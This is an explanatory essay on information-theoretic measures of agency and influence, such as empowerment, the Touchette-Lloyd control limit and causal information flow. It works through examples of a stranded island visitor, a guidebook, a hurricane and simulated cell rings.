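Even when the island's lack of news is corrected for, the measure gives the visitor only the same score as a relay. Its most generous version uses the environment that maximises each score, while still allowing only two possible observations. The best environment for the visitor makes each valley wet or dry by the toss of a coin. They stay after a wet reading and move on after a dry one, so their route records seven tosses and they, like the relay, score 7 bits.

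Requiring empowerment as well as plasticity, as Abel and colleagues suggest, excludes a relay whose output disappears down a wire. But suppose the relay is in a room with an echo, so that its next input matches its last output three times in four. A perfect relay still has no empowerment beyond its first step, because its past inputs already determine each output. A faulty relay that flips one symbol in ten does have some:

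- The next input differs from the last one 30% of the time, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about it. Knowing the relay's output lowers this to 0.81, so the relay has 0.07 bits of empowerment per step.
- The next output also differs from the last one 30% of the time. Knowing the relay's input lowers the uncertainty from 0.88 bits to 0.47, so the relay has 0.41 bits of plasticity per step.

By this test, the broken relay is an agent but the working one isn't. Abel and colleagues call their condition a speculation and leave a full analysis for later. In the discussion with Gopnik, Abel said that the two quantities were meant as parts of an account of agency that still lacked goals and internal models of the world. Adding goals would separate the visitor, who is looking for water, from the relay, which has no goal.

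### How ignorance limits influence

Plasticity is not enough, but the visitor's ability to react is essential for measuring their influence. Suppose they can observe only whether the valley they are in has water. Before setting out, they write down a list of valleys to visit, and they follow it whatever they see. The last valley on the list has water with probability 1/8, whichever valley it is and however long the list, so the final observation carries no information about which list they chose. Their empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues originally defined it, is 0 bits, the same as the guidebook's.

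This version is called **open-loop** because nothing the agent sees can change its plan. If the visitor knew where the water was, even an open-loop plan would be enough. They could walk to it or to any other valley, and each choice would have a certain and different result, so they would have 1 bit.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* explains that an agent with no idea what state the world is in has only "context-free" empowerment, which may be zero, and that information about the starting state can raise the score but never lower it. The score is highest when calculated by an outside observer who knows everything. This observer would give the uninformed visitor 1 bit, since a route to the water exists. By that reasoning, someone who doesn't know a lock's combination and has one attempt has the power to open it, because one of the combinations would work.

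Wilson and colleagues distinguish more carefully between subjective empowerment, the control an agent believes it has, and true empowerment, what it can actually do, which may be less than the environment allows. They expect exploration to raise empowerment by reducing uncertainty, as reading the sign did for the agent in the T-shaped maze. This describes the stranded visitor well after they have explored, but we want a score for the visitor on arrival, when they can do almost nothing except explore.

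*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) extends empowerment by letting later actions depend on earlier observations. This is called **closed-loop** or feedback empowerment. The visitor now chooses between methods of searching instead of lists of valleys. One method is to try each valley in turn and stay where there is water, which the visitor will have found after n moves with probability n/8. The opposite method is to stay in the first valley if it is dry and leave if it has water, so that the visitor is always somewhere dry from the second move on. The visitor's influence is the capacity of the channel from the choice of method to the final observation.

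| Moves | Chance of ending at water when seeking it | Chance when avoiding it | Influence with a fixed list | Influence with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 2/8 | 0 | 0 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 4 | 4/8 | 0 | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 6 | 6/8 | 0 | 0 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 7 | 7/8 | 0 | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The visitor knows where the water is after seven looks but may need one more move to get there. By the eighth move, they can guarantee either result and have as much influence over it as someone who knew the water's location from the start.

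Fixed lists score zero only if the final observation alone is scored. If every observation counts, even a fixed list has some influence, because two readings from the same valley must agree while readings from different valleys may not. Over two moves this influence is about 0.19 bits, although no list makes finding water on a given day any more likely. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the score with feedback and the whole history is always at least as high as the score for fixed plans or for the final state alone. In their switchboard example, where every action has a known result, open-loop and closed-loop empowerment are equal. Feedback helps the visitor because the visitor does not know in advance what each action will lead to.

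Feedback also helps when an agent knows the layout but not where it will end up. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, trained programs to reach as many different places as they could on a grid. After each step, the environment pushed the program in a random direction. In the largest version, with four rooms and 25 moves, a program that could see only its start and end points could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different places (2.2 bits), while one that could see where it was along the way could reach 45.9 (5.5 bits).

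Gregor and colleagues also built a grid with a dangerous open square. On half of its cells, only moves left or right were safe, and on the other half, only moves up or down. A wrong move sent the agent to a corner from which it was hard to escape. Because moves sometimes failed, an agent following a fixed list of moves soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. Exact calculations showed that open-loop empowerment in the square was low and fell as the lists got longer, so an agent maximising it would have preferred to stay in the narrow corridor connected to the square. An agent that looked before each move could cross the square safely. They point out that most people can drive around a city, but almost anyone who fixed every turn of the wheel in advance would crash.

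Some recent work still uses fixed plans even when the agent has something to find out. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) calculates empowerment for an agent looking for hidden food by listing every possible sequence of actions in advance. The score can be above zero because the observation includes the agent's own position, but it doesn't count the agent's ability to change course after glimpsing the food.

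For the stranded person, the measure has to allow feedback and enough time, and it has to cover everything the person could do, not just what they actually do. With eight moves, it gives the person 1 bit of influence over reaching water as soon as they arrive, and it would give the same on a third or fourth island, while the guidebook gets 0 bits on all of them.

If the visitor has the strength for only one move, feedback comes too late to help. They have no way to make finding water more likely, so their influence over reaching it is 0 bits. They can still choose any of the eight valleys, so if we also count which valley they end up in, their influence is 3 bits.

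## A guessing game: how much information influence requires

The visitor would need to learn something about the island before having any influence over reaching water in a single move. A theorem from control theory sets a minimum on how much the visitor would need to learn. It also connects measures of information with measures of influence, which have so far ranked the guidebook and the visitor in opposite orders.

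### Five hidden bits

*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, illustrates it with a game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its entropy. Without interference, the entropy would be 5 bits.

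A **blind policy** chooses actions independently of the state of the world, so a blind player picks a string without seeing any part of the hidden one. Entering 00000 achieves nothing, since a match then outputs the same string as a mismatch. Any other entry is slightly useful. If the player always enters 11111, the output is 00000 in two cases out of 32 (when the hidden string is 00000 or 11111), it is never 11111, and the other 30 strings each appear once in 32. The entropy is

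(2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 = 4.94 bits

and no blind player can do better.

A **sighted policy** lets actions depend on the state of the world. Suppose the player sees the first few bits of the hidden string, copies them and fills the remaining places with 1s. With two bits visible, this matches all four strings that end in 111. The output is then 00000 in 5 cases out of 32, and 27 other strings appear once each:

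(5/32) × log₂(32/5) + (27/32) × 5 = 4.64 bits

| Bits seen | Hidden strings matched, out of 32 | Output entropy | Reduction from 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 5 |

The first bit lowers the output entropy by only 0.09 bits, and the fifth lowers it by 2.83.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

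Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published a general limit on such reductions in 2000. Let X be the state of the world before the action, A the action and Y the state afterwards. Then

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

where B is the largest reduction that any blind policy can achieve. They summarise the result by saying that each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce the entropy by at most one extra bit. This is true of the total but not of each bit in turn, as the fifth bit in the game shows. The player who sees everything has 5 bits of information and achieves a reduction of 5, which is within the limit of B + 5.

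The proof that they give in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* works by sorting the cases according to the action.

1. Take only the rounds in which the player enters one particular string, a. The hidden string may be more predictable in these rounds than in general, because the player chose a for a reason. But within this group the player always does the same thing, just as a blind player would. The reduction within the group therefore can't exceed B, so H(Y|a) ≥ H(X|a) − B.
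2. Averaging over all the groups gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
3. Someone who doesn't know what the player entered is at least as uncertain about the output as someone who does. So H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
4. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information.

When the player who sees four bits enters 10111, for example, the hidden string is either 10110 or 10111, and the output is either 10110 or 00000, so the uncertainty is 1 bit both before and after. When they enter 00001, the hidden string is either 00000 or 00001, but the output is 00000 in both cases, so the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to none.

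That last group shows why B has to be a maximum over all starting distributions. Seeing part of the string changes the distribution the player faces, sometimes to one where a fixed entry works unusually well. A fixed entry can turn only one other string into 00000, so it can erase only the difference between two possibilities, which is at most 1 bit. It erases a full bit if those two strings are the only possible ones and are equally likely. So B is 1 bit in this game, although a blind player who faces all 32 strings erases only 0.06 bits.

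Using 0.06 in the formula would make it false. Suppose a player sees the whole string and copies it, except that when it is 00000 they enter one of the other 31 strings at random. The output is always 00000, so the reduction is 5 bits. But the random entries lower the mutual information between the action and the hidden string to (31/32) × log₂ 31 = 4.80 bits. Adding 0.06 gives 4.86 bits, which is less than the 5-bit reduction, while adding 1 gives 5.80.

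### Working backwards from the output

The theorem also lets an observer infer that a player has information. If the output entropy falls by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83, the player's actions must share at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits with the hidden strings. The player in the table with this score has 4 bits, so the inference is correct but weak.

A different experiment gives a stronger lower bound. If the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1, the same player matches every time and the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, which implies that the player has at least 3 bits of information. *Proof Explained* also describes a harsher game, in which a mismatch outputs one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. A blind player can't reduce entropy at all in that game, so B is 0 and the same experiment implies at least 4 bits, which is exactly how much the player has.

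Some systems become less predictable by themselves, so B is negative and a controller needs information just to keep things as they are. Touchette and Lloyd simulated one, the logistic map, a simple formula whose successive values vary chaotically. At one of the points where they tried to hold the value steady, small uncertainties grew by about half at each step. By their theorem, a controller there needs at least 0.59 bits per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. They followed about 10,000 simulated trajectories for each setting. No controller exceeded the theorem's limit. Controllers whose sensors rounded off the value came close to it, while those with randomly noisy sensors fell well short.

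### Walking to the water in one go

The theorem applies to the island if we imagine the eight valleys in a ring. The visitor makes one uninterrupted walk of up to seven valleys clockwise, and the state of the world is how many valleys ahead the water lies. A walk of three valleys changes that distance by three, but it never turns two different distances into the same one, so B is 0. The distance starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, so a visitor who always ends up at the water must have 3 bits of information about where it is.

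The guidebook contains exactly this information. A visitor who follows the edition that is right nine times in ten has 2.25 bits of information, and the entropy of their final distance from the water falls by 2.25 bits, to 0.75, so they make full use of the book. The book itself doesn't move, but in this example the information stored in it limits how much influence the visitor can have.

### Five bits of information and no reduction

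Another player sees the whole hidden string and always enters its opposite, changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. If the hidden string is 01100, they enter 10011. Each entry identifies the hidden string exactly, so the mutual information is 5 bits, the maximum possible. But the two strings never match, so the output is always the hidden string and its entropy stays at 5 bits, a worse score than that of the player who enters 11111 without looking.

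Counting information only when it shows up in a thing's actions might exclude the encyclopaedia, but it would still count the opposite-string player, who achieves nothing. If a device flipped each bit between the keyboard and the computer, this player would become a perfect one, with the same mutual information. Under the theorem, information is necessary for control beyond the blind limit, but having it doesn't guarantee any control.

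Control does not always need information. *Proof Explained* describes a computer where one particular entry resets the output whatever the hidden string was. A blind player who always makes this entry reduces the entropy by 5 bits without any information. Touchette and Lloyd compare blind control to a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. If the computer instead outputs 00000 whatever the player enters, the entropy also falls by 5 bits, but the player has no influence over the output. B is 5 bits for both computers, so the theorem does not distinguish between them.

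### When one bit is worth hundreds

The one-for-one limit is specific to entropy reduction. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) used a different definition of control and found that a single bit of observation could allow arbitrarily many bits of control. In the example, a rule depends on whether the first part of an action matches what the agent observed.

Something similar happens with empowerment. Suppose a panel has a thousand switches that control a thousand lamps, but only after someone turns a key. The key must go left on half of such panels and right on the other half, and turning it the wrong way leaves every lamp off. A person who knows the right way has 1,000 bits of empowerment over the lamps. A person who doesn't know gets the pattern they chose only half the time, and has about 500 bits. Knowing which way to turn the key, which is one bit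 of information, therefore adds about 500 bits of empowerment.

The person who has to guess still has plenty of empowerment, because they can cause many different results. But ignorance greatly limits their ability to make a varied situation turn out the same way each time, which is what the theorem is about.

### What the best policy reveals about a world

The theorem covers a single action. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) asked how much information an agent needs if it acts repeatedly and has a goal. Their environments have n states and m actions in each state, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A policy assigns one action to each state. The goal is a reward that depends on the state, added up or averaged over time.

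Suppose each of the eight valleys has four paths, and each path leads to different valleys with fixed probabilities. A walker wants to spend as much time as possible in the valley with water. A policy specifies one path for each valley, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 policies. If we know nothing about the paths, how much do we learn about them by finding out which policy is best?

Harwood and colleagues answer with a counting argument. Suppose one policy is best on a given island, and compare it with any other policy. In each valley where the two policies choose different paths, we swap the destinations of those paths. The second policy now leads exactly where the first did before, so it is best on the altered island. Because the swap is reversible, it pairs each island where the first policy is best with one where the second is, so every policy is best on an equal share of all possible islands.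 Ties are possible but have zero probability, because they require exact coincidences.

Each policy's share is 1/65,536. Learning which one is best therefore narrows down the island by a factor of 65,536, which is worth 16 bits. In general, there are mⁿ policies, and the mutual information between the environment and the best policy is

I = log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m

The walker has to choose the right path out of four in each of eight valleys, and each choice takes 2 bits. A complete description of the island would take far more bits, because the paths have 224 independent probabilities, each of which could have endless decimal places.

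The result rests on several assumptions:

- All environments are equally likely beforehand, or at least relabelling the actions makes no difference to how likely they are. If we already knew that the first path in each valley usually led to water, learning the best policy would tell us less. For other starting probabilities, n log₂ m is the maximum.
- The agent always sees exactly which state it is in.
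- The policy has no memory or randomness, and it is exactly optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must carry.
- The reward differs between at least two states. If every valley were equally good, any policy would do.

The reward can otherwise be anything, so a walker who wants to avoid water as much as possible also has a best policy that carries 16 bits. That policy is the worst possible one for finding water. The best and worst walkers at finding water therefore carry the same amount of information, much like the perfect player and the opposite-string player. A guidebook that printed the best path for each valley would also carry 16 bits.

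A single success also doesn't prove that a walker has information about the island. A walker who chose a path for each valley by tossing coins would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of finding the best policy. Even if they found it, their policy would carry no information about the island, for the same reason that the careless printer's lucky copy didn't. A process has the 16 bits of information only if it would have found the best policy on a different island too.

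### Agents with many goals

Harwood and colleagues' walker needs to know which path is best but not how good it is. An agent with many goals needs to know more. In *General agents contain world models* (2025, listed in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*), Richens, Abel and colleagues consider agents that accept a goal as an instruction. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and may offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does reasonably well on enough of these goals, an observer can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

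We offer the agent pairs of bets. Suppose we want to know how often a certain path leads to valley two. We ask a walker to take the path 100 times and to bet on arriving in valley two either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. The walker's first move commits them to one bet. A competent walker picks the likelier bet, so we can vary the number 30 to find where the choice changes. That number is close to the number of arrivals the walker should expect.

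If the agent achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate on every goal with up to n steps, the error in the estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a path leads to valley two half the time, an agent that performs perfectly on goals of up to 201 steps reveals this probability to within 0.05. An agent that succeeds at half the best possible rate still reveals it to within 0.07. The precision therefore depends more on the length of the goals than on perfect performance.

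Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. An environment of that size has 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent that was optimal for a single reward would reveal a total of 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits about them.

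They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not reveal any probability, even roughly. This doesn't contradict Harwood and colleagues, because learning which of two paths is better provides information without showing how good either is.

Richens and colleagues contrast their result with the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often summarise as saying that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. They object that the older theorem shows only that the state determines the controller's action, so a controller that took the same action in every state would count as a model. Their own theorem establishes more. They say it shows that the agent's behaviour contains a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

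Their proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world and doesn't act randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that neither assumption is needed if the agent achieves more than half of the best possible success rate. Cifuentes's proof even covers a world in which every state looks the same. The agent has to choose the right bet at the start, but it can then wander at random and may reach its goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent in such a world could be optimal while knowing nothing about it. How much an agent must know to succeed therefore depends partly on whether its goals are about the world or about its own observations.

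### Learners, and outcomes nobody wants

The theorems establish how much information a successful agent must have, but none of these results measures how well an ignorant agent, such as the visitor who has just arrived, can acquire it. Searching the valleys one by one is the best that anyone in the visitor's position could do, and it takes them from 0 bits to 3. But the best policy for their island is to go straight to the water, so the result for optimal policies doesn't apply to them. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply either, because it describes an agent that is already competent. Touchette and Lloyd leave memory, learning and adaptation to future work.

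The theorem about entropy also doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Suppose a visitor on the ring of valleys misreads the guidebook and always walks one valley too far. Their final distance from the water is the same every time, so its entropy falls from 3 bits to 0. The reduction is as large as for a visitor who always reaches the water, even though this one dies of thirst. The same thing happens in one of Touchette and Lloyd's own examples, where a controller is supposed to set a bit to 0 by either flipping it or leaving it alone. If its sensor is always wrong, the bit always ends up as 1, yet by their criterion this controller does as well as one with a perfect sensor.

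In their first paper, Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires limiting entropy but also requires more. In the second, they suggest that some applications may need a different quantity, such as the distance to a target. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg have since extended the analysis to a broader class of costs. *Proof Explained* includes among its open problems a version for expected utility, which would weight each outcome by how much the agent wants it.

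Harwood and colleagues include a goal, the reward, but somebody has to specify it before the calculation starts. Measures of steering towards a target have the same problem. The 16 bits can't be used to work out the goal, because they are the same whether the walker is looking for water or avoiding it.

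## A hurricane and a widely read book: influence without agency

The guidebook's empowerment was 0 bits only because we decided that the book has no actions. Most guidebooks have readers, and a different name on the page would send them to a different valley. A book that people follow could therefore have a lot of influence.

### From correlation to information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, looked for a way to measure causal effects in bits. To trace the water in a river, people add a dye that the river doesn't already contain and see where it turns up. The equivalent for information is to set one variable from outside, independently of everything else, and see which other variables change. The **information flow** from X to Y is

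I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) ]

where the sum in the denominator runs over every value x′ that X can take. This is the mutual information between X and Y in an experiment where someone sets X at random, using each value as often as it normally occurs.

Suppose the islanders all know where the water is and walk there every day without opening a book. Across the eight versions of the island, their destination matches the correct guidebook, so the two have 3 bits of mutual information. But if we paste another valley's name into the book, the islanders still go to the same place, so the information flow from the book to the islanders is 0 bits. The book and the destination match because the location of the water determines both.

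A causal effect can also be undetectable from observation alone. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, which we can picture as two lamps, one lamp starts on and the other off, and at every step each copies the other's last state, so both blink. Each lamp's own past is enough to predict its next state, so the transfer entropy between them is 0 bits. But switching one lamp by hand changes the other at the next step, and the information flow is 1 bit. If each lamp instead reversed its own state and ignored the other, the blinking would look the same, but the information flow would be 0.

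*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) points out that directed information also has this problem. This is why the visitor who found water by walking to it scored 0 bits of empowerment under the conservation law, even though forcing them to walk elsewhere would have changed what they saw next.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, measured transfer entropy and information flow in a simulated row of on/off cells. Transfer entropy from each cell to its neighbour on the right was 0.080 bits per step, while information flow was 0.523. Transfer entropy was low because much of the row repeated a fixed pattern, so a cell's own past already predicted its future well. Information flow was higher because changing a neighbour would have broken the pattern. They recommend using information flow first, to find out what affects what.

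### Three bits of influence from a page

Some readers have no way of knowing where the water is except from the book. If we set the text to each of the eight names equally often, and each reader walks to the valley named, 3 bits of information flow from the page to the reader's position. A visitor who chooses freely also has 3 bits of influence over their own position, so the book has as much influence over a reader's position as the visitor has over their own.

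The equal mix of names matters because Ay and Polani weight each setting by how often it normally occurs. If a printer always printed "valley five", the flow would be 0 bits, even though another name would send people elsewhere. To make the score comparable with empowerment, we have to use the mix that gives the largest flow.

If a reader follows the book only half the time and otherwise picks a valley at random, the flow to that reader's position falls to 0.78 bits. With a thousand such readers, the most crowded valley would almost certainly be the one the book names, so the flow to the whole crowd is close to 3 bits again, which is the maximum for eight possible texts. A bestseller that sends a million people to a dry valley therefore has no more influence in bits than a copy with one reader who always follows it.

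An encyclopaedia has more articles and so more bits. If a gazetteer covers a thousand islands with eight valleys each, and one reader on each island goes to whichever valley it recommends, the gazetteer has 3 bits of influence over where each reader goes, or 3,000 bits in total. A person who could travel to any one of the 8,000 valleys has about 13 bits.

*Wikipedia Matters* (Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues, 2020) reports an intervention of this kind on a real encyclopaedia. Popular cities attract longer articles, so a correlation between articles and tourism would have proved little. The researchers therefore picked two of four language editions at random for each of 60 Spanish cities. They added about 2,000 characters and a photo to each of those 120 pages, then counted hotel nights by tourists from the matching countries. The additions increased nights by about 9% in the tourist season,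 and by about 33% where the page had been very short. Some of the additional tourists had probably switched from other cities.

A 9% increase in stays is large for a hotel, even though it corresponds to very little information flow. Suppose a longer article raises a tourist's chance of staying in a city from 1% to 1.09%. If the longer and shorter articles are equally likely to be chosen, the information flow from that choice to the tourist's decision is about 0.00001 bits. Bits measure how well we could infer the cause from the effect, which can be a poor guide to how much the effect matters.

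*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises the more basic objection that an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the undisturbed system. For example, if we set the guidebook's text at random, seven copies in eight will be wrong, and readers who keep arriving in dry valleys will stop trusting it. The book has 3 bits of influence only because its usual editions are accurate, and a long enough experiment would destroy that influence.

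### The hurricane and the black hole

Suppose a hurricane will flood one of eight towns on a coast. If we could set its path, we could choose which town floods, so the path has 3 bits of influence over the coast. If the storm could also have any of four strengths, each leaving a recognisably different amount of damage, it would have 5 bits. A resident who can only choose between staying and leaving has 1 bit. The hurricane had almost no valuable information in the swap test, but that doesn't reduce its influence.

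Black holes are a less familiar test case. In the comments on *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an essay about the parts that make up an agent, one reader tests proposed definitions of agency by checking whether a black hole would qualify as an agent. Under definitions based on optimisation or compression, it tends to qualify. The reader isn't sure whether the definitions are wrong, our intuitions are wrong, or black holes really are a kind of agent that the laws of physics provide.

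Measuring influence doesn't exclude black holes as agents either. If we could put a black hole in any of eight places, the stars around it would follow different orbits in each case, which gives 3 bits of influence. But if we change matter that has already fallen in, without changing the hole's total mass, charge or spin, nothing outside changes and the score is 0. The same black hole gets different scores because we chose to set a different variable.

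The commenter was responding to a definition from active inference, in which an agent is something that maintains a boundary called a **Markov blanket**. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside give no further information about each other. The definition's defender argued that rocks don't qualify because a push on the surface moves the whole rock, so a rock is all boundary and has no inside. The defender speculated that black holes might be agents whose actions are all internal. This accepts the counterexample instead of answering it, and an agent with only internal actions could not steer anything outside itself.

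### Counting only a thing's own actions

A natural reply is that influence should count only if it starts with the thing itself. The book and the hurricane don't meet this condition, because a writer chose the book's words and the surrounding winds push the hurricane along.

But human actions have outside causes too. A visitor who follows the guidebook goes where it directs them. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables we include in the causal model. If the model contains only the text and the visitor's destination, the text is the starting point. If we add the printer, the text becomes an intermediate cause. If we add the visitor's upbringing and the advice they heard on the ferry, the visitor's decision becomes an intermediate cause as well.

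We could instead count only direct effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) uses information flow to measure the total effect of one variable on another, and the flow with an intermediate variable held fixed to measure the direct effect. If we fix the reader's decision, changing the page no longer changes where the reader goes, so the book's direct influence is 0 bits. But if we fix the movements of the reader's legs, the reader's decision also has 0 bits of direct influence. This rule would also exclude a general who gives orders.

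The direct effect can also exceed the total effect, so we can't treat it as a share of the total. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, a coin toss affects a final device by two routes that always cancel out, so the toss has no total effect on the device. If we hold one route fixed, the toss has 1 bit of influence along the other.

### Crediting the editors, or the reader and the book together

Perhaps the influence belongs to the people who wrote the book, as we often say. *Wikipedia Matters* offers some support for this view. Volunteers decide what a Wikipedia article contains, and in that sense its influence is theirs. When Hinnosaar and colleagues added text to the Dutch edition, other users deleted all of it within a day. In the other three languages, about 93% of the new text was still there after roughly four months.

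However, a page can have influence that no editor gave it. Suppose the editors always know the right valley, but one time in ten the printer mistakenly prints one of the other seven names, chosen at random. The information flow from the editors' choice to the reader's destination is then 2.25 bits. The flow from the page to the destination is 3 bits, because readers follow a misprint just as they follow a correct entry. We can't subtract the editors' share from the page's score to find the page's own influence because, as Ay and Polani note, information flows don't add up as flows of water do.

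We could also treat the reader and the book as one system. Suppose the island has only two valleys, half the guidebooks are wrong, and half the readers do the opposite of what they read. Changing whether a book is right has no effect on how often its readers find water, because correcting it helps the obedient readers as much as it harms the contrary ones. Changing whether a reader obeys has no effect either. But anyone who controlled both could decide for certain whether the reader reached water. The reader and the book have 0 bits of influence each and 1 bit together, so scoring them separately can't show how much each contributes. LuValle and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show why adding up the scores of a system's parts can miss what the parts do jointly.

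### Choosing the boundary

Treating a reader and a book as one system means moving the boundary of the agent. Abel and colleagues hold that there is often no single correct place to put it. In their example, a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes. The boundary could enclose the whole network and the program's random number generator, or only the network's last few layers, and the choice affects important properties such as which policy is best.

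In their account, a complete frame also specifies the causal variables, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. The last two are especially permissive. Any system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A guidebook could likewise have the goal of sending people to valley five.

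I think this correctly describes the problem but doesn't solve it. If every score depends on a frame, people can choose whether to count the book's text as an output according to whether they like the resulting 3 bits. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but they mention Dennett's suggestion that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful. That would distinguish the reader from the book. Knowing that a reader wants water helps us predict what they will do if the path floods or the book gets lost. Saying that the book wants people to visit valley five adds nothing to the fact that "valley five" is on the page.

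### The book as one component of an agent

*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* divides agency into goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation and the capacity to plan, and allows different systems to supply them. On this account, the guidebook supplies awareness, while the reader supplies the goal, the plan and the capacity to act. A hurricane has an enormous capacity to act but no goals, awareness or capacity to plan.

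This explains how the page can determine where people go without being an agent. Its text has influence because it is connected to a system that has the parts the page lacks, and a closed copy with the same text has no influence. The view is also a problem for anyone who wants to measure agency with a single number, because 3 bits of awareness and 3 bits of capacity to act are different kinds of contribution.

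One commenter doubted that the components separate so cleanly. Capable agents make plans to improve their own awareness, which ties awareness to goals and to action. The stranded visitor, for example, starts without the awareness that a guidebook would supply, but gains it by looking. A guidebook that lacks the right valley's name can't add it without someone's help.

### Influence in both directions

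A book that people read but never alter has influence in only one direction. LuValle and colleagues propose a framework that measures both directions, along with how long a system retains a change. They divide a simulated world into a candidate agent and its environment, toss a coin to decide whether to flip one part of it, and compare what follows with what would have happened otherwise. Three averages, each between 0 and 1, summarise the results:

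- X, outward influence, is how widely a flip inside the agent changes the environment.
- Y, inward influence, is how widely a flip in the environment changes the agent.
- S, retention, is how much of the agent a flip inside it still affects later on, when the environment is held to its original course.

They combine these into a coupling score C = S(X + Y), a directional score D = S(X − Y) and a reciprocal score B = 2S√(XY). We can apply the formulas to some idealised cases:

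| Case | X | Y | S | C | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed guidebook | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guidebook that every reader obeys and nobody alters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relay that passes signals both ways and keeps nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System with full influence both ways and full retention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The obeyed guidebook gets the highest possible value of D, so outward dominance would be a very bad measure of agency. LuValle and colleagues reject it for a related reason, which is that a perfectly reliable, balanced controller would score 0. The reciprocal score does exclude the guidebook, but only if we calculate it separately for each book. In a library where people read half the books without writing in them and write in the other half without reading them, X and Y both average 1/2 and S is 1. B is therefore 1, although no single book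 has influence in both directions.

Their main simulations used a ring of 210 on/off cells, each updating according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Ten adjacent cells were the candidate agent and followed one rule, while the other 200 followed another. The researchers tried 2,000 pairs of rules with 16 random starts each, and tracked the effects of each flip for 32 steps. Coupling was above zero for 1,625 pairs and averaged 0.023 over all 2,000. Influence was mainly outward in 725 pairs and mainly inward in 900.

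In the control cases, every cell followed the same rule. The coupling score was 0 when cells kept their state, because nothing crossed the boundary, and also when they copied a neighbour, because the change soon left the agent. Under a third rule, which records whether the sum of a cell's two neighbours is odd, coupling was 0.12, even though the cells had no task and nothing to regulate. A second kind of system, a network of 32 on/off nodes, had average coupling below 0.002 and no clear imbalance in either direction.

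The boundary also affected these results. For one pair of rules, influence was mainly inward when the agent was six cells wide and mainly outward when it was twenty. Widening the agent also changed which rule the extra cells followed, so this doesn't show what would happen if an observer redrew the boundary without changing the rules. Retention has a drawback too, because a system that promptly repaired the flipped cell would score low on S, and an ink mark that never changes would score high.

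LuValle and colleagues call information exchange necessary for adaptive regulation but not sufficient. Their proof that a controller needs information also gives a minimum amount, for a controller that must match a yes-or-no challenge through three links: its sensor, its internal channel and its actuator. If it fails with probability ε, below one half, each link must carry at least

1 − H(ε) bits

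where H(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. In their benchmark, the sensor and actuator each made errors 10% of the time and the internal channel 5%. The controller succeeded in 78.8% of trials, which requires at least 0.25 bits per link, and its links actually carried 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53. An otherwise identical controller that reversed every action had the same three numbers and succeeded in 21.2%.

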